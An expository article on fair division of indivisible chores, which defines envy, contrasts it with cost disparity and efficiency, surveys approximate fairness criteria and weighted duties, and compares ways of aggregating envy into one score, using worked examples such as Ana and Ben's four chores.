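# Envy as a measure of unfairness when costs are shared out: defining it, minimising it and weighing it against total cost

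## Allocating costly tasks and the idea of envy

Fair division is the study of how to share things out among people who value them differently. Much of it deals with things people want, such as an inheritance or a cake. The rest deals with burdens that somebody has to take on, such as night shifts, delivery rounds, housework or the clean-up of a polluted river. The division with the lowest total cost tends to give these burdens to whoever can bear them at the lowest cost. Envy is one way to measure how unfair such a division is. In the technical sense, one party envies another if it would rather have the other's share than its own, and the amount of envy is how much its cost would fall if it switched.

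### The model

There are n agents, who may be people, vehicles or firms, and m chores. Each chore is indivisible and must go to exactly one agent, so an allocation splits the chores into n bundles, A_1 to A_n, some possibly empty. Each agent i has a cost function c_i, which gives the agent's cost for any bundle and is zero for the empty bundle.

Most of the theory assumes that costs are additive, meaning that a bundle costs the sum of what its chores cost individually. This isn't always true, since two deliveries in the same street cost less together than separately, and a second night shift in a row may cost more than the first. But with additive costs, a problem takes much less information to describe. Four chores can form sixteen possible bundles, and four numbers are enough to specify what each bundle costs an agent.

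Ana and Ben, who have four chores to divide, will serve as the running example. Their costs, in some common unit such as euros, are these:

| | w | x | y | z | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

Real agents may struggle to fill in such a table. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* that the burden of a workload depends on effort, inconvenience, expertise and time pressure, so people may have no stable figure to report. They may also prefer not to report one, because costs can reveal their abilities and constraints. But they can often say reliably which of two workloads they would rather have. These comparisons are enough to establish whether one person envies another, though not by how much.

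### The no-envy test

An allocation is envy-free (EF) if

c_i(A_i) ≤ c_i(A_j) for all agents i and j.

The same cost function stands on both sides. When Ana looks at Ben's bundle, what counts is the cost it would have for her, and Ben's own cost for it is irrelevant. Suppose Ana does y and Ben does w, x and z. Ana bears a cost of 3 and would bear 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in Ben's place, so she has no envy. Ben bears 3 + 4 + 8 = 15 and would bear only 5 in Ana's place. Ben's pairwise envy towards Ana, max(0, c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j)) in general, is 10. (Some papers use "envy" for other comparisons, chiefly the gap between the costs that agents actually bear.)

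Each comparison uses only one agent's cost function, so Ana's and Ben's costs need not be in the same units. If all of Ben's costs were multiplied by a hundred, the same allocations would pass. Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, counts this among the test's main attractions because it avoids the controversial step of comparing one person's welfare with another's. Velez also notes that the test rejects an allocation only when the bias is plain, meaning that somebody would be better off in somebody else's place. A manager who divides tasks and pay among employees of equal rank could use a passing allocation to document that nobody suffered discrimination.

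An allocation can be free of envy even if the shares are unequal. Someone with an easy job and a low salary may not want to trade with someone who has a hard job and a high salary.

The word "envy" is slightly misleading, because in ordinary speech it means an unpleasant feeling about another person's good fortune. Thomson (2007), in the survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, explains that the economic term refers only to an operation on an allocation: one exchanges the bundles and checks whether anyone prefers the result. An agent who cares only about its own bundle can "envy" in this sense, and the standard model assumes that all agents are like this. More neutral names have been proposed, including "permutation-proof", but "envy" has remained the usual term.

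Accounts of the test's origin differ. Computer scientists often cite a 1958 puzzle book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern, who wondered how to share brandy among three people who disagree about which glass holds the most. *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) cites both that book and a 1974 article by the economist Hal Varian. Economists usually credit Duncan Foley, who in 1967 proposed to "ask each person to imagine changing places with every other" and to call the allocation equitable if nobody wanted to move. Varian replaced the change of places with a comparison of bundles, which is equivalent as long as people do not mind what the others receive.

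The idea is older than any of these. Heilmann and Wintein (2021), in *No Envy*, showed that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen introduced it as a criterion of fairness in 1930, in a Dutch journal with few readers abroad. Tinbergen seems to have got it from his doctoral supervisor, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. In a blog post on the discovery, Heilmann and Wintein repeat a story Tinbergen told the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm in the 1960s. As a doctoral student, Tinbergen had asked Ehrenfest what fairness was, and Ehrenfest replied that if neither of us wants what the other has, then presumably that is fair.

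### Two meanings of efficiency

Fairness is only half of the problem, since an allocation can also be wasteful. There are two common ways to say so.

Total cost is the sum over agents of each agent's cost for its own bundle. With additive costs and no other requirement, giving each chore to the agent with the lowest cost for it minimises the total. Ana has the lower cost for all four chores, so the minimum-cost allocation gives her everything, at a total cost of 10. Ben's empty bundle would cost her nothing, so her envy of him is also 10, the highest it can be under any allocation. She gets all the work because she is better at it, which is roughly the complaint that envy is meant to measure.

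Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement. An allocation is Pareto-optimal when no other allocation lowers one agent's cost without raising another's. In the earlier case, Ana does y and Ben does the rest, at costs of 3 and 15. If Ana takes w and x instead and Ben takes y and z, Ana's cost is still 3 and Ben's falls to 13, so the original allocation was not Pareto-optimal.

Any allocation with the lowest total cost is Pareto-optimal, since making one agent better off without making another worse off would lower the total. But a Pareto-optimal allocation need not have the lowest total cost. Giving all four chores to Ben costs 20, twice the minimum, and is Pareto-optimal because any change would give Ana a chore and raise her cost from zero. Of the sixteen ways to divide the chores between Ana and Ben, thirteen are Pareto-optimal, so requiring Pareto optimality rules out very few.

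A classical result links Pareto optimality to total cost. *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) states it for fractional Pareto optimality, a slightly stricter property that also rules out improvements that would split a chore between agents. An allocation has this property exactly when it minimises a weighted total cost, Σ w_i c_i(A_i), for some choice of positive weights w_i. If Ana's costs have a weight of 4 and Ben's a weight of 1, hers become 4, 8, 12 and 16, each above Ben's cost for the same chore, so the weighted total is lowest when Ben does everything. Plain total cost is the case where all the weights are equal. Minimising it assumes that Ana's and Ben's units of cost can be added together and that a unit matters equally whoever bears it. Pareto optimality requires neither assumption, so it leaves much of the choice between allocations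 open.

Neither sense of efficiency measures fairness. Giving every task to Ana is Pareto-optimal, and so is giving every task to Ben, but each allocation leaves one person with as much envy as that person could have. Some of the early economic literature used "fair" for allocations that were both envy-free and efficient. Thomson keeps the two requirements separate, which is better here because the interesting cases are those in which they conflict.

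### Why envy can be unavoidable

If burdens were divisible, giving each agent an equal part of every burden would remove envy, because all bundles would be identical. Economists working on divisible goods could therefore seek Pareto-optimality as well, and Thomson sets out the standard theorem that, under ordinary assumptions about preferences, some allocation is both envy-free and Pareto-optimal. The usual proof gives everyone the same budget and lets them trade in a market, so nobody envies another agent's bundle because they could have bought it and chose not to.

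The easy solution is not available when chores are indivisible. Suppose z is the only chore. If Ana does it, she bears a cost of 4 and would bear 0 in Ben's place. If Ben does it, he bears a cost of 8 and would bear 0 in Ana's place. These are the only two allocations, so one of them always envies the other. The same argument works whenever there are fewer chores than agents, because at least one agent receives nothing and anyone with a costly chore would rather be that agent. *EFX for Additive Chores* (2026) gives this case as an example of how small an instance with no envy-free allocation can be.

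The argument depends on the requirement that every chore be done. If z could be left undone, nobody would envy anybody, just as two children would have no reason to envy each other if their cake were thrown away.

One response is to excuse small amounts of envy, as the criterion EF1 does by setting aside a single chore. Another is to measure envy, which helps someone choose between two imperfect allocations. Both allocations of z fail the pass-or-fail test, but one would leave Ana with an envy of 4 and the other would leave Ben with an envy of 8.

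Measuring envy requires a common unit, which the test itself did not, and so loses part of the test's appeal. Saying that Ben's 8 is worse than Ana's 4 assumes that their numbers are comparable. This may be unobjectionable when costs are in euros or hours, but it is much more questionable when people report costs on a private scale of unpleasantness, because Ben could shrink or inflate his figure just by using the scale differently. Li and colleagues therefore rescale each agent's costs so that all the chores together cost 1. This removes the arbitrary units but also discards real differences. If z is the only chore, Ana's envy and Ben's would both be exactly 1, and the measure would not distinguish between the two allocations. Anyone who measures envy has to decide whether Ben's higher numbers reflect a heavier burden or only a different use of the scale.

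### Two terms from computing

With two agents and four chores, it is easy to list all sixteen allocations and pick the best. With n agents and m chores there are n^m allocations, and listing them all soon becomes impractical. According to Lin and colleagues, the largest problem recorded on Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions for the public, had 9 participants and roughly 1,400 items, which gives a number of possible allocations about 1,336 digits long.

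A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems, but the question, known as P versus NP, was still without a proof in late November 2026, when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described the latest attempts. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a computer may still be able to solve a particular case of moderate size.

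An integer linear program is a standard form for handing such a case to a computer: minimise a weighted sum of variables, subject to equations and inequalities that are themselves weighted sums, with the variables restricted to whole numbers. To put a chore allocation into this form, let x_ij equal 1 if agent i does chore j and 0 otherwise. Ana and Ben need eight such variables. Four equations, one per chore, ensure that exactly one of them does each:

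x_Ana,j + x_Ben,j = 1 for j = w, x, y, z.

The total cost to minimise is the sum of all eight variables, each multiplied by its entry in the table. Without the whole-number restriction this becomes an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly even at large sizes. The ordinary version may split chores when further conditions come in, and a condition on envy is one of these. It fits the format well. For Ana to have no envy, the variables must satisfy

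x_Ana,w + 2x_Ana,x + 3x_Ana,y + 4x_Ana,z ≤ x_Ben,w + 2x_Ben,x + 3x_Ben,y + 4x_Ben,z,

with her own costs on both sides. Ben's condition has the same form with 3, 4, 5 and 8 as the multipliers and the two names exchanged.

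## Choosing which costs envy compares

"Envy" has more than one meaning in research on shared burdens, and an allocation that has no envy in one sense can have a lot in another. Economists and computer scientists usually compare what two bundles would cost the same agent. Logistics researchers more often compare the costs different agents actually bear. Either comparison may need adjusting if the organiser has its own costs or if some agents have a duty to do more than others.

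### Own-cost envy and cost disparity

The no-envy test, in which each agent judges both bundles by its own costs, suits tasks such as housework. One person may prefer cooking to cleaning and another the opposite, and no outside standard makes either of them wrong.

Cost disparity is the gap between the highest and lowest costs that agents actually bear:

max_i c_i(A_i) − min_j c_j(A_j).

Fair-division researchers call an allocation equitable when this gap is zero. J, Dhamal and Jain (2025), in *The Multi-Stage Assignment Problem*, call the gap "envy". Their example is a supplier that makes parts for several competing car manufacturers and wants none of them to face much higher delivery costs than the others.

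The gap is meaningful only if everybody's costs are in the same unit and a unit counts the same whoever bears it. Hours and kilometres are the usual choices. In *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016) surveyed research on planning delivery rounds and found that most studies balance the length of the drivers' tours, in distance or time, while fewer balance the amount delivered. In one of the surveyed studies, balancing lengths and balancing loads produced noticeably different plans. Another option is the number of customers, since a driver with forty short stops may have a harder day than one with a long motorway run.

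If all agents have the same cost function, own-cost envy and cost disparity coincide. Agent j's bundle would cost agent i what it costs agent j, so the largest envy between any two agents is the highest cost minus the lowest. This is common in routing, because identical vans cover a given route at the same cost. It also holds in the model that J and colleagues use, where a route's cost doesn't depend on who takes it, so calling the gap "envy" isn't misleading there.

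Ana and Ben have different costs, and for them the two measures give opposite answers:

| Ana does | Ben does | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Largest envy | Cost disparity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, z | x, y | 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| y, z | w, x | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 14 |

When Ana does w and z, she bears a cost of 5 and Ben bears 9. Neither wants to swap, because Ana's cost would still be 5 and Ben's would rise to 11. When Ana does y and z instead, each bears a cost of 7. Ben still doesn't want to swap, but Ana could do his chores for 3, so she has an envy of 4. The total cost is 14 in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either division.

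The measures can diverge much further. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three chores, which cost one agent 2, 50 and 50 and the other 97, 4 and 1. If the first agent does only the first chore and the second does the rest, they bear costs of 2 and 5. If they exchange bundles, they bear 100 and 97. The disparity is 3 in both cases, but neither agent envies the other in the first, while in the second their envy is 98 and 92. Minimising disparity alone could therefore lead to either allocation.

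A similar problem arises in route planning, because a planner can always make a route longer. If two drivers cover 40 and 60 kilometres, a 20-kilometre detour for the first removes the disparity without helping anyone. *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants* (2019) warns that optimisation methods can lengthen every route in this way when their goal is to minimise the gap. Matl and colleagues mention a study in which the same goal led to unnecessary waiting time.

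### Changing one agent's units

Suppose Ana switches to counting in half-hours while Ben still counts in hours. Her costs for the four chores double to 2, 4, 6 and 8. She still envies Ben under the same allocations as before, because both sides of her no-envy condition have doubled.

The same change can break equality of costs, because c_i(A_i) = c_j(A_j) has a different agent's costs on each side and the change affects only one of them. Ana and Ben's equal costs of 7 and 7 become 14 and 7, and no allocation now gives them equal costs. The smallest possible gap is 1, and the envy-free allocation is one of those that achieve it, with costs of 10 for Ana and 9 for Ben.

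Rescaling everybody's costs to the same total removes this dependence on units. Doubling Ana's costs does this, since both totals are then 20. But if the original figures were all in hours and Ben really does take twice as long, the unscaled comparison is better.

### Satisfying both approximately

With indivisible chores, exact fairness is often impossible by either measure, so researchers have studied relaxed versions. EF1 permits envy if removing some single chore from the envious agent's own bundle would eliminate it. EFX is stricter, since the envy must disappear whichever chore is removed. EQ1 and EQX make the same allowances for differences in cost. Under EQ1, if one agent bears a higher cost than another, removing some single chore from its bundle must bring its cost down to the other's or below.

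Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, studied whether a single allocation can satisfy both kinds of relaxation. In the easy case of binary chores, which cost each agent either 0 or 1, an allocation that is both EFX and EQX always exists for any number of agents, without rescaling.

Their method first spreads the chores that everyone dislikes as evenly as possible, so that each bundle has k or k + 1 of them. Each remaining chore costs at least one agent nothing, and the algorithm places these so that every agent ends up with a cost of k or k + 1. Every bundle would cost any agent at least k, because it contains at least k chores that everyone dislikes, so both envy and disparity are at most 1. The algorithm also ensures that an agent who envies another, or has a higher cost than another, has only chores that cost it 1, so removing any one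 of them eliminates the difference.

Freeman and colleagues described a simpler method for binary chores in 2020. It gives each chore to someone who doesn't mind it, if there is such a person, and hands out the rest in turn. The result is Pareto-optimal, but it satisfies only a weaker form of EFX and EQX that disregards chores that cost their owner nothing. Suppose Ana does one chore she dislikes and one she doesn't mind, while Ben does nothing. Removing the chore she doesn't mind doesn't reduce her envy, so this allocation satisfies the weaker form but not the stricter one.

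Binary goods, which each agent either wants or doesn't, are harder. An agent can take on a chore it doesn't mind at no cost to itself, and its bundle looks no better to anyone else. But giving a leftover good to an agent who wants it may put that agent too far ahead of the others, and if it goes to an agent who doesn't want it, those who do may envy that agent's bundle. Hosseini and colleagues assume that every agent wants the same number of goods, and prove that an allocation satisfying EF1 and EQ1 always exists for up to seven agents. (For goods, one removes an item from the better-off agent's bundle.) They also give a counterexample with 113 agents and 341 goods, which the AI model GPT-6 Astra found. The cases from 8 to 112 agents are open.

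In the counterexample, each agent wants 165 of the goods, and 83 agents want the same 165, so at least one of them gets no more than one good that it wants. EQ1 then limits every agent to two wanted goods. For any four goods, some agent wants all four. If a bundle had four goods, that agent would still want at least three of them after removing one, but would have at most two wanted goods of its own, which EF1 forbids. So no bundle can have more than three goods, and the 113 bundles can hold at most 339 of the 341 goods.

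Chores lose their advantage when costs can take more than two values. If every agent's costs have the same total, an allocation that satisfies both EF1 and EQ1 always exists for two agents, but may not exist for three. The paper's example has eight chores, each costing the first agent 12.5. The other two agents find one chore very heavy and the remaining seven light, at slightly over 2 each for the second agent and 1 each for the third.

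The first agent cannot do two or more chores, because one of the others would then not have the heavy chore and would bear less than 12.5, contrary to EQ1. If the first agent did nothing, or only a light chore, another agent would have at least four chores and would envy the first agent even after dropping the worst of them, contrary to EF1. So the first agent must do only the heavy chore. EF1 then requires the others to split the seven light chores four and three. Either way, the second agent bears more than 4 even after dropping a chore and the third bears at most 4, so EQ1 fails.

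These examples are constructed, and real ones may be less difficult. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) tested preferences that people had entered on the Spliddit website and found that approximate envy-freeness, approximate equality and Pareto optimality were often achievable together.

### Costs that fall on the organiser

So far the agents have borne all the costs. In disaster relief they receive food, water and medicine, and somebody else pays for the transport. Fairness then depends on what each agent receives, and the bill is a separate quantity. If v_i(A_i) is the value of agent i's bundle to agent i, and k_i(A_i) is what the organiser pays to deliver it, the organiser wants to minimise

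k_1(A_1) + … + k_n(A_n), subject to v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for all i and j,

or subject to some relaxed version of the condition.

Suppose two villages each need a water tank, and there are two identical tanks. Delivery costs 50 per tank to the near village and 300 to the far one. Sending both tanks to the near village costs 100, but the far village will envy it. Sending one to each costs 350 and leaves no envy. The delivery costs still differ by 250, but neither village pays them, so narrowing that gap would not reduce any inequality the villages experience.

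Deltl (2026), in *Minimizing the Cost of EFx Allocations*, studies a problem of this kind, in which the organiser looks for the cheapest allocation that satisfies EFX. All recipients place the same value on any given bundle, but delivery costs vary by recipient. Deltl assumes the shared valuation because it guarantees that an EFX allocation exists.

Organisers can also have opinions about who should get what. Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Division with Allocator's Preference*, mention a parent who thinks the elder child would run the family companies better, and a government that distributes land, money and teachers among schools. They give the organiser its own estimate of what each item is worth to each agent, alongside the agents' own values. One of their examples has two agents and three items:

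| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own values | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's own values | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Organiser's values for agent 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Organiser's values for agent 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the agents take turns to pick, agent 1 gets items 1 and 2, agent 2 gets item 3, and neither envies the other. But the organiser values agent 2's item at 0 and agent 1's bundle at 3. Giving items 1 and 3 to agent 1 and item 2 to agent 2 satisfies EF1 on both the agents' values and the organiser's. Bu and colleagues prove that such an allocation always exists for two agents, but their guarantees are weaker for larger groups with unrestricted values.

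### Unequal duties

Equal treatment is the wrong standard if one person works full time and another one day a week. The usual adjustment is to give each agent a positive weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and to divide costs by it. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *Weighted EF1 Allocations for Indivisible Chores*, call an allocation weighted envy-free if

c_i(A_i)/w_i ≤ c_i(A_j)/w_j for all agents i and j.

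For chores, a larger weight means a larger obligation. Wu and colleagues have in mind people such as team leaders, who are expected to take on more. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) notes another use, in which each agent stands for a group and its weight is the group's size.

Suppose Ana works three days for every one of Ben's, so their weights are 3/4 and 1/4. With two agents and additive costs, the condition means that neither bears more than their weight times their own total cost. Ana may bear up to 7.5 of her 10, and Ben up to 5 of his 20. If Ana does w, x and z, she bears 7 and Ben bears 5 for y, so the condition holds for both. Under equal weights, this allocation would give Ana an envy of 4. The allocation that was envy-free under equal weights now fails, because Ben's cost of 9 exceeds his limit of 5.

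Weighted envy-freeness, like the unweighted kind, is often impossible, but Wu and colleagues showed that its EF1 version is always achievable. Their method first makes a list of turns, giving each turn to the agent with the fewest so far relative to its weight. The agents then pick in reverse order, each taking the remaining chore that costs it least. If Ana wins the opening tie, the list is Ana, Ben, Ana, Ana. In reverse order, Ana takes w and x, Ben takes y, and Ana is left with z, which is the allocation above.

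The reversal is essential, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. Two agents have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and there are three chores, one almost free and two that cost 1. If the agents follow the list forwards, the one with the smaller duty takes the almost free chore and the other is left with both costly ones. Mahara later proved that there is always an allocation that is both weighted EF1 and Pareto-optimal.

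Unequal weights are a bigger obstacle to stricter guarantees. Two agents with equal duties can always satisfy EFX, but *Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements* (2023) gives a case in which two agents with unequal duties cannot satisfy the weighted version. Lin, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting EFX and fPO Allocations for Binary Chores*, prove that weighted EFX is always possible for binary chores, even along with fractional Pareto optimality. They also show that this guarantee fails if each agent may have any two cost levels instead of 0 and 1.

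### Which comparison to use

The choice depends on whose judgement of a burden counts, and on whether one agent's costs can be compared with another's.

Own-cost envy is the natural measure when the agents' own judgement counts and their cost figures are private. It needs no common unit, and agents can check it by looking at what the others have to do. Cost disparity suits cases with an outside measure that everyone accepts, such as hours on a timesheet. Agents can't check cost disparity if they see only the others' bundles and not what those bundles cost them.

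Experiments give some support to both equality and envy-freeness. Freeman and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe, who asked groups to agree on a division of indivisible goods within a time limit. The groups chose equal outcomes far more often than envy-free ones. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) had online participants play pirates sharing treasure. Participants judged envy-free allocations fair more often than allocations with any other property in the study. Equality was not one of those properties, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result. Participants also judged their share more favourably when they could see everyone's bundles but not how the others valued them. Both experiments used goods, and people may react differently to chores.

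If the agents bear none of the cost, the organiser should apply the envy test to what they receive and consider the cost separately. If the agents have unequal duties, either measure can be weighted by dividing each agent's costs by that agent's weight before comparing them. The weights should be set before anyone sees the allocation, because otherwise they could be chosen to justify a very lopsided one.

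For Ana and Ben, the answer depends on what the numbers in their table measure. If they are hours, and the two are colleagues on the same contract, there is a good case for giving each of them 7 hours of work, even though Ana would rather have Ben's tasks. If they are private ratings of unpleasantness, Ana's 7 can't be compared with Ben's, and Ana should do w and z.

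## Turning envy between pairs into one number

Ana and Ben can avoid envy altogether if Ana does w and z. Often every allocation leaves some envy, and someone has to choose among them. A score allows the allocations to be ranked, although a low score doesn't prove that an allocation is fair. For a team of ten, the score has to combine 90 pairwise comparisons into one number. Constructing it requires deciding how to measure one agent's envy of another, how to combine an agent's envy of several others, and how to combine the results across agents.

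### Difference or ratio

Suppose again that Ana does y and Ben does w, x and z. Ben's cost is 15, and it would be 5 in Ana's place. His envy is 10 if measured as the difference c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j), or 3 if measured as the ratio c_i(A_i)/c_i(A_j). A ratio of 1 or less means no envy.

The ratio doesn't depend on the unit. If Ben measures his costs in minutes instead of hours, the difference rises to 600 but the ratio is still 3. However, the ratio doesn't reflect how large the costs are. Someone with two minutes of work who envies a colleague with one minute has a ratio of 2, and so does someone with sixteen hours of work who envies a colleague with eight.

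The ratio is undefined when the other bundle costs nothing. If Ana does everything, her ratio is 10/0. If w were the only chore and she did it, her ratio would be 1/0. Treating both as infinite makes ten hours of extra work count the same as one, and inverting the fraction doesn't help, because both then become 0. This is a common problem with chores, since somebody always has an empty bundle when there are fewer chores than agents. Huang and Lu (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Approximating Maximin Share Allocation of Chores*, point out that for indivisible items even approximate envy-freeness is impossible. This is because empty bundles are sometimes unavoidable, so no finite ratio is always achievable.

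The difference stays finite, but it can be negative. The economists Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proposed several scores in 1974, which Bosmans and Öztürk (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of envy*, review. One of these scores adds up all the differences, including the negative ones, so Ana's relief at not being Ben offsets Ben's envy of Ana. With additive costs, this has an odd consequence. The sum over all pairs is

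Σ_i Σ_j [c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j)] = n × total cost − Σ_i c_i(all chores),

because each agent's own cost appears n times and the bundles together contain every chore. The last term is the same for every allocation, so minimising this score just minimises total cost. For Ana and Ben, the score is 2 × 14 − 30 = −2 for the envy-free allocation and 2 × 10 − 30 = −10 when Ana does everything. The allocation that gives Ana as much envy as she can have therefore gets the best score of all. Feldman and Kirman themselves doubted that other people's misfortune should compensate anyone, and they proposed another version that replaces negative differences with zero. Pairwise envy does the same.

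### One agent's envy of several others

Suppose three people share five chores, and each chore costs every person 1. If they split the chores 2–2–1, two people envy the third by 1. If they split them 3–1–1, one person envies each of the others by 2.

One option is to record only each person's largest pairwise envy. This gives (1, 1, 0) for the 2–2–1 split and (2, 0, 0) for the 3–1–1 split, and both add up to 2. The other option is to add up each person's pairwise envies. This gives (1, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 0), so the 2–2–1 split has half the total envy of the 3–1–1 split.

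There is a good argument for using an agent's largest pairwise envy. Fleurbaey (2008), in *To Envy or To Be Envied?*, measures the intensity of an agent's envy by the smallest transfer that would leave the agent envying nobody. If costs are in money, this equals the largest pairwise envy, because a transfer big enough to remove that envy also removes the rest. An agent could also take only one other agent's place at a time, so summing the gains from several swaps counts gains that the agent could never have together. However, the sum reflects whether an agent is worse off than one other or worse off than everybody, and the largest envy does not.

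If only rankings are available, one can count how many others an agent envies. *The Cost and Complexity of Minimizing Envy in House Allocation* (Madathil, Misra and Sethia, 2024) does this for problems in which everybody gets exactly one item, such as a house or an office. Criteria like EF1 are useless there, because setting aside one item leaves nothing to compare.

### Combining the agents

The usual ways to combine the agents are to count the envious ones, take the largest envy or add up all the envy. Suppose a planner has a shortlist of three plans, with these envy vectors:

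| Plan | Envy vector | Envious agents | Largest envy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (6, 0, 0) | **1** | 6 | 6 |
| Q | (3, 2, 2) | 3 | **3** | 7 |
| R | (4, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | **5** |

The planner chooses P using the count, Q using the maximum and R using the sum. The planner measures every agent's envy in the same way each time, so the choices differ only because of how the planner combines those measurements into one number.

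Madathil and colleagues give an example with four people and four houses. In one allocation, only one person is envious, and envies all three others. In another, three people envy one person each. The first allocation is better if we count envious people, and the second is better if we take the largest number of people that anyone envies. The total number of envious pairs is three in both.

Counting envious agents does not require measuring how much they envy, but it works poorly for chores because giving all the work to one person can produce a better score than sharing it. In the five-chore example, giving one person every chore leaves one person envious, while the 2–2–1 split leaves two. Fleurbaey proves a broader limit for cases in which a government divides a fixed budget to compensate people for handicaps. No reasonable ranking based only on who envies whom can then guarantee equal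 well-being to people who differ only in circumstances beyond their control.

The maximum depends only on the most envious agent, so it rates (4, 4, 4) and (4, 0, 0) as equally good. Fleurbaey describes a refinement by Kotaro Suzumura that compares the largest entries first, then the second largest if those are equal, and so on. Suzumura's entries were the numbers of people each agent envies, but the method also works for amounts of envy. The sum includes everyone's envy but doesn't depend on how it is spread, so it rates (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2) as equally good.

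Another weakness of plan Q is that every agent envies someone. Suppose each agent points to the agent whose bundle it likes most. Following the pointers eventually leads round a circle. If each agent on the circle takes the bundle it wants, it has its favourite and envies nobody. The others keep their bundles and are no more envious than before. *Fair Allocation Rules* gives the general result that at least one agent envies nobody at any Pareto-optimal allocation. So Q can't be the best of all possible allocations, though it may be the best plan on a shortlist.

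A measure can combine each agent's envy of the others in one way and then combine the results across agents in another. One of the objectives in *The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation* (2024) is to minimise the largest total envy of any agent, which adds up each agent's envy and then takes the maximum across agents. Bosmans and Öztürk describe a measure of Fleurbaey's that takes each agent's maximum envy and then adds these up across agents.

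### Compromises between the sum and the maximum

An ordered weighted average sorts the envy vector from largest to smallest, e_1 ≥ e_2 ≥ … ≥ e_n, and then gives each position a weight:

α_1 e_1 + α_2 e_2 + … + α_n e_n.

The weights belong to positions, not agents, so no agent gets special treatment. For three agents, weights of (1, 0, 0) give the maximum and (1, 1, 1) give the sum. Weights that decrease gradually, such as (3, 2, 1), lie in between.

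Shams, Beynier and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing and balancing envy among agents using Ordered Weighted Average*, compare two allocations whose envy vectors are (0, 3, 2) and (4, 0, 1). Both add up to 5, but one agent has most of the envy in the second. Sorting each vector from largest to smallest gives (3, 2, 0) and (4, 1, 0). With weights of (3, 2, 1), the scores are 13 and 14, so the first, more balanced allocation is preferred because its score is lower.

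Shams and colleagues call these averages fair if the weights never increase from one position to the next. A fair average never gets worse when one unit of envy moves from a more envious agent to a less envious one, provided the gap between them was at least one unit. Economists call such a move a Pigou–Dalton transfer. Changing (4, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 0) is an example.

Choosing the weights (3, 2, 1) over (4, 1, 1) is hard to justify, but Lorenz dominance sometimes makes the choice unnecessary. The Lorenz vector of an allocation lists the largest envy, then the sum of the two largest, then the sum of the three largest, and so on. One allocation Lorenz-dominates another if no entry of its Lorenz vector is higher and at least one is lower. In the example, (0, 3, 2) has the Lorenz vector (3, 5, 5) and (4, 0, 1) has (4, 5, 5), so the first allocation dominates the second.

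If one allocation dominates another, no fair ordered weighted average will score it worse. For three agents, with L_1, L_2 and L_3 as the entries of the Lorenz vector, one can rewrite the average as

(α_1 − α_2)L_1 + (α_2 − α_3)L_2 + α_3 L_3.

None of the multipliers is negative if the weights never increase, so lower Lorenz entries can't raise the score.

The planner's shortlist has these Lorenz vectors:

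- P: (6, 6, 6)
- Q: (3, 5, 7)
- R: (4, 5, 5)

R dominates P, the plan chosen by the count, so P is ruled out. Neither Q nor R dominates the other. Weights of (3, 2, 1) give Q a score of 15 and R 14, while weights of (4, 1, 1) give Q 16 and R 17. The planner still has to decide whether sparing the most envious agent one unit of envy is worth two more units of total envy.

Shams and colleagues show that optimising an average of the agents' values for their own bundles can miss an envy-free allocation. Minimising an average of the envy vector with positive weights always finds an envy-free allocation if there is one, because that average is zero only when every entry in the vector is zero. They also write this minimisation as an integer program. A planner with a budget can look for the cheapest allocation that no other allocation Lorenz-dominates.

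### The envy index

Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2019), in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, proposed an envy index alongside the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality. The Gini index compares what different agents have, so it is a relative of cost disparity. For goods, with u_i as agent i's value, the envy index is

Σ_i Σ_j max(0, u_i(A_j) − u_i(A_i)) / Σ_i u_i(all items).

In their example, three people hire three cars:

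| | Alice's value | Bob's value | Carol's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Skoda | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Toyota | 3 | 1 | 8 |

If Alice takes the Toyota, Bob the Skoda and Carol the Renault, Alice envies Bob by 5 and Bob envies Carol by 1. The total envy is 6 and all the values add up to 55, so the envy index is 6/55, or about 0.11. (The paper prints 6/110, half of what its formula gives.) The cars are worth 3, 7 and 18 to the people who have them, which gives a Gini index of 0.36.

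The Gini index doesn't distinguish between two other allocations, since it is 0 for both. In one, everybody has a car they value at 8, only Carol is envious, and the envy index is 0.18. In the other, everybody has the car they like least, which they value at 1, and the envy index is 0.84.

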